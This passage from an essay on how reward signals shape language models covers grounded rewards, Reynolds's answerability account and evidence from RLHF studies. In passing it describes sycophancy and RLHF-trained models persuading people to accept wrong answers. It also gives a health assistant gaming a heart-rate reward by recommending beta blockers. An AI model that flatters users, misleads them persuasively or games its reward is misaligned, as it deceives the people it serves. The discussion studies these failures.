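| Result of an action | Catches it if an agent writes to a ministry in Warsaw and the letter comes back | Catches it only after a leap day, if someone compares the bills with the actual stays |

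The AI judge does better on the program because its training text includes the rule for leap years but not the news from Poland. Consequences can reveal both mistakes, but perhaps too late to help the model, which may be out of use by 2028. Combining the signals therefore makes sense. An AI judge that suspects a problem with February could write a test, and running it would show whether the problem exists without anyone having to wait for a leap year.

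### Silver and Sutton's case for consequences

Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should come mainly from the consequences of a system's actions. They call the usual ratings "prejudgement", because an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. This limits what a system can learn, since it can't discover a strategy that raters fail to appreciate. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and people moved past such explanations by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore recommend "grounded" rewards, based on signals from the environment such as exam results, heart rate or the strength of a new material.

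People can supply grounded rewards too. A reward is grounded if it is given after the consequences are known, whether it comes from a person or an instrument. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who judges the recipe on paper doesn't. The castaway who built both catapults also gave one, while most of InstructGPT's raters had to judge responses before seeing their consequences.

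This is convincing for cakes and new materials, but Silver and Sutton overstate the limit when they write that systems trained on human judgment can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Those systems are limited by what raters can recognize, and people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, such as an elegant proof.

The argument works less well for qualities such as politeness and relevance, which depend on how people take a reply rather than on a separate fact to be discovered later. A rater who finds a reply rude is already experiencing one of its consequences. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) uses RLHF as an example of learning from external, grounded feedback. That seems right for politeness but too generous for facts about Poland, which don't depend on how a rater responds.

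A varied panel of raters gives better evidence than a single user of what a phrase means or whether it is rude, because these norms depend on how speakers generally respond. A remark can be an insult even if the person who hears it laughs it off. Silver and Sutton could answer that only the person who received the reply can give the relevant reaction, just as only someone who has eaten the cake can say how it tasted. This is partly right, since a hired rater may not know what the user wanted to find out.

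*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, agrees with Silver and Sutton that systems need signals based on what happened, but objects that their account leaves out learning from others through language. For example, a child can learn from her parents that a mushroom is poisonous without tasting it.

Someone also has to choose which consequences to reward. If a health assistant's reward were a low resting heart rate, it might recommend beta blockers instead of exercise. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal and adapts when users report how satisfied they are. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning from consequences. But the rewards would still ultimately depend on user satisfaction, so they would share its weaknesses.

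Silver and Sutton accept that their approach doesn't guarantee a system will do what people want. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with much of their forecast but firmly denies that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

### Past corrections and new errors

A reward can improve a model during training and still leave it unable to correct a mistake afterwards. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that this problem is separate from whether the model's words refer to things. Reynolds doesn't dispute the arguments that they do. The model's "Warsaw" could refer to Warsaw even if nothing in the system could reveal that the government had moved.

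Reynolds distinguishes two ways facts can constrain an answer. In the first, *derivative answerability*, a model inherits the constraint from past corrections. Scientists have remeasured things and editors have fixed textbooks, and a model that learns from the resulting text benefits from their work. This works only if people made the corrections to fit the facts. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the effects of many revisions, but people made those to make the text more persuasive.

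With *live answerability*, a new discrepancy can affect what the system produces now. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If a calibrated instrument produces the sentence, a change in the sample would change it, but the sample makes no difference if a text-only model writes the sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports.

A live route to the facts doesn't guarantee that a system can repair its mistakes. For that, Reynolds lists five requirements, which a chatbot that searches the web could meet in the Polish case as follows:

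1. News of the move reaches the chatbot (target access).
2. The chatbot registers that the news conflicts with "Warsaw" (detectability).
3. The web page doesn't just repeat the chatbot's own mistake, as a page written by a similar chatbot might (independence).
4. The conflict is specific enough to show what needs to change (attribution).
5. The chatbot changes its answer to "Kraków" in time to help the user (effective uptake).

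A training run with a proof checker or unit tests can meet all five, within the limits of what the check covers. After training, the model keeps the benefit only as inherited constraint. Reynolds points out that practising sums with a checker doesn't enable a model to judge whether a figure reported today is correct. A user who corrects a chatbot provides a live route, but the correction's effect ends with the conversation unless the system stores it.

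Human ratings are different because they directly measure approval. What raters approve of is itself a fact, and RLHF can make a model respond to it very accurately. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Ratings can correct a model's errors about the world only if raters rely on something that would change if the facts changed, such as an up-to-date record or a test result.

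The distinction between past correction and live routes is useful whether or not the rest of Reynolds's account predicts anything new. In one proposed test, searching records should help with medical questions that published guidelines can answer, and a measuring tool should help with questions about a particular patient's condition. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against the account. But Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, based only on what relevant information a system has, could predict the same pattern. The fuller account would have to predict new cases better than the simpler theory does.

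### Conversational fit before accuracy

Reynolds also predicts that human preference judgments will improve a model's conversational fit before its answerability. Answerability isn't the same as accuracy, since an answer can be right by luck, but the prediction implies that truthfulness should improve mainly where raters have good evidence about the facts. This has yet to be tested, though some existing results are relevant.

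Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, which fits the prediction. Wen and colleagues' main result, that RLHF led people to accept more wrong answers while accuracy hardly changed, also fits. But Lambert notes that preference training alone can improve performance in mathematics and coding, so it affects more than style.

The evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. RLHF made its outputs more popular with raters but also more likely to contain made-up facts, which fits the prediction. But its answers about popular misconceptions improved greatly. This could still fit the prediction, because the raters may have known these misconceptions were false.

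The reading model that Wen and colleagues trained became hardly any more accurate even when its reward came from people who had unlimited time to check arguments against a passage. This result is harder to explain, because on Reynolds's account accuracy should have improved when those people had the evidence in front of them. They may not have read carefully, or the reward model may have learned what persuasive arguments look like without learning how to check them against the passage. The reading model was capable of learning more, since it did better when the true answers supplied the reward.

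These results mostly compare models before and after training, so they can't show which improvement came first. A direct test would be to save copies of a model throughout preference training and measure each copy's conversational fit and accuracy. The questions should be too obscure for raters to answer from memory, and half of the raters should have a reliable reference work. If Reynolds is right, training on either group's ratings will soon make the model better at conversation, but only ratings from the group with the reference work will make it much more accurate. If both groups' ratings improved accuracy equally and equally early, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.
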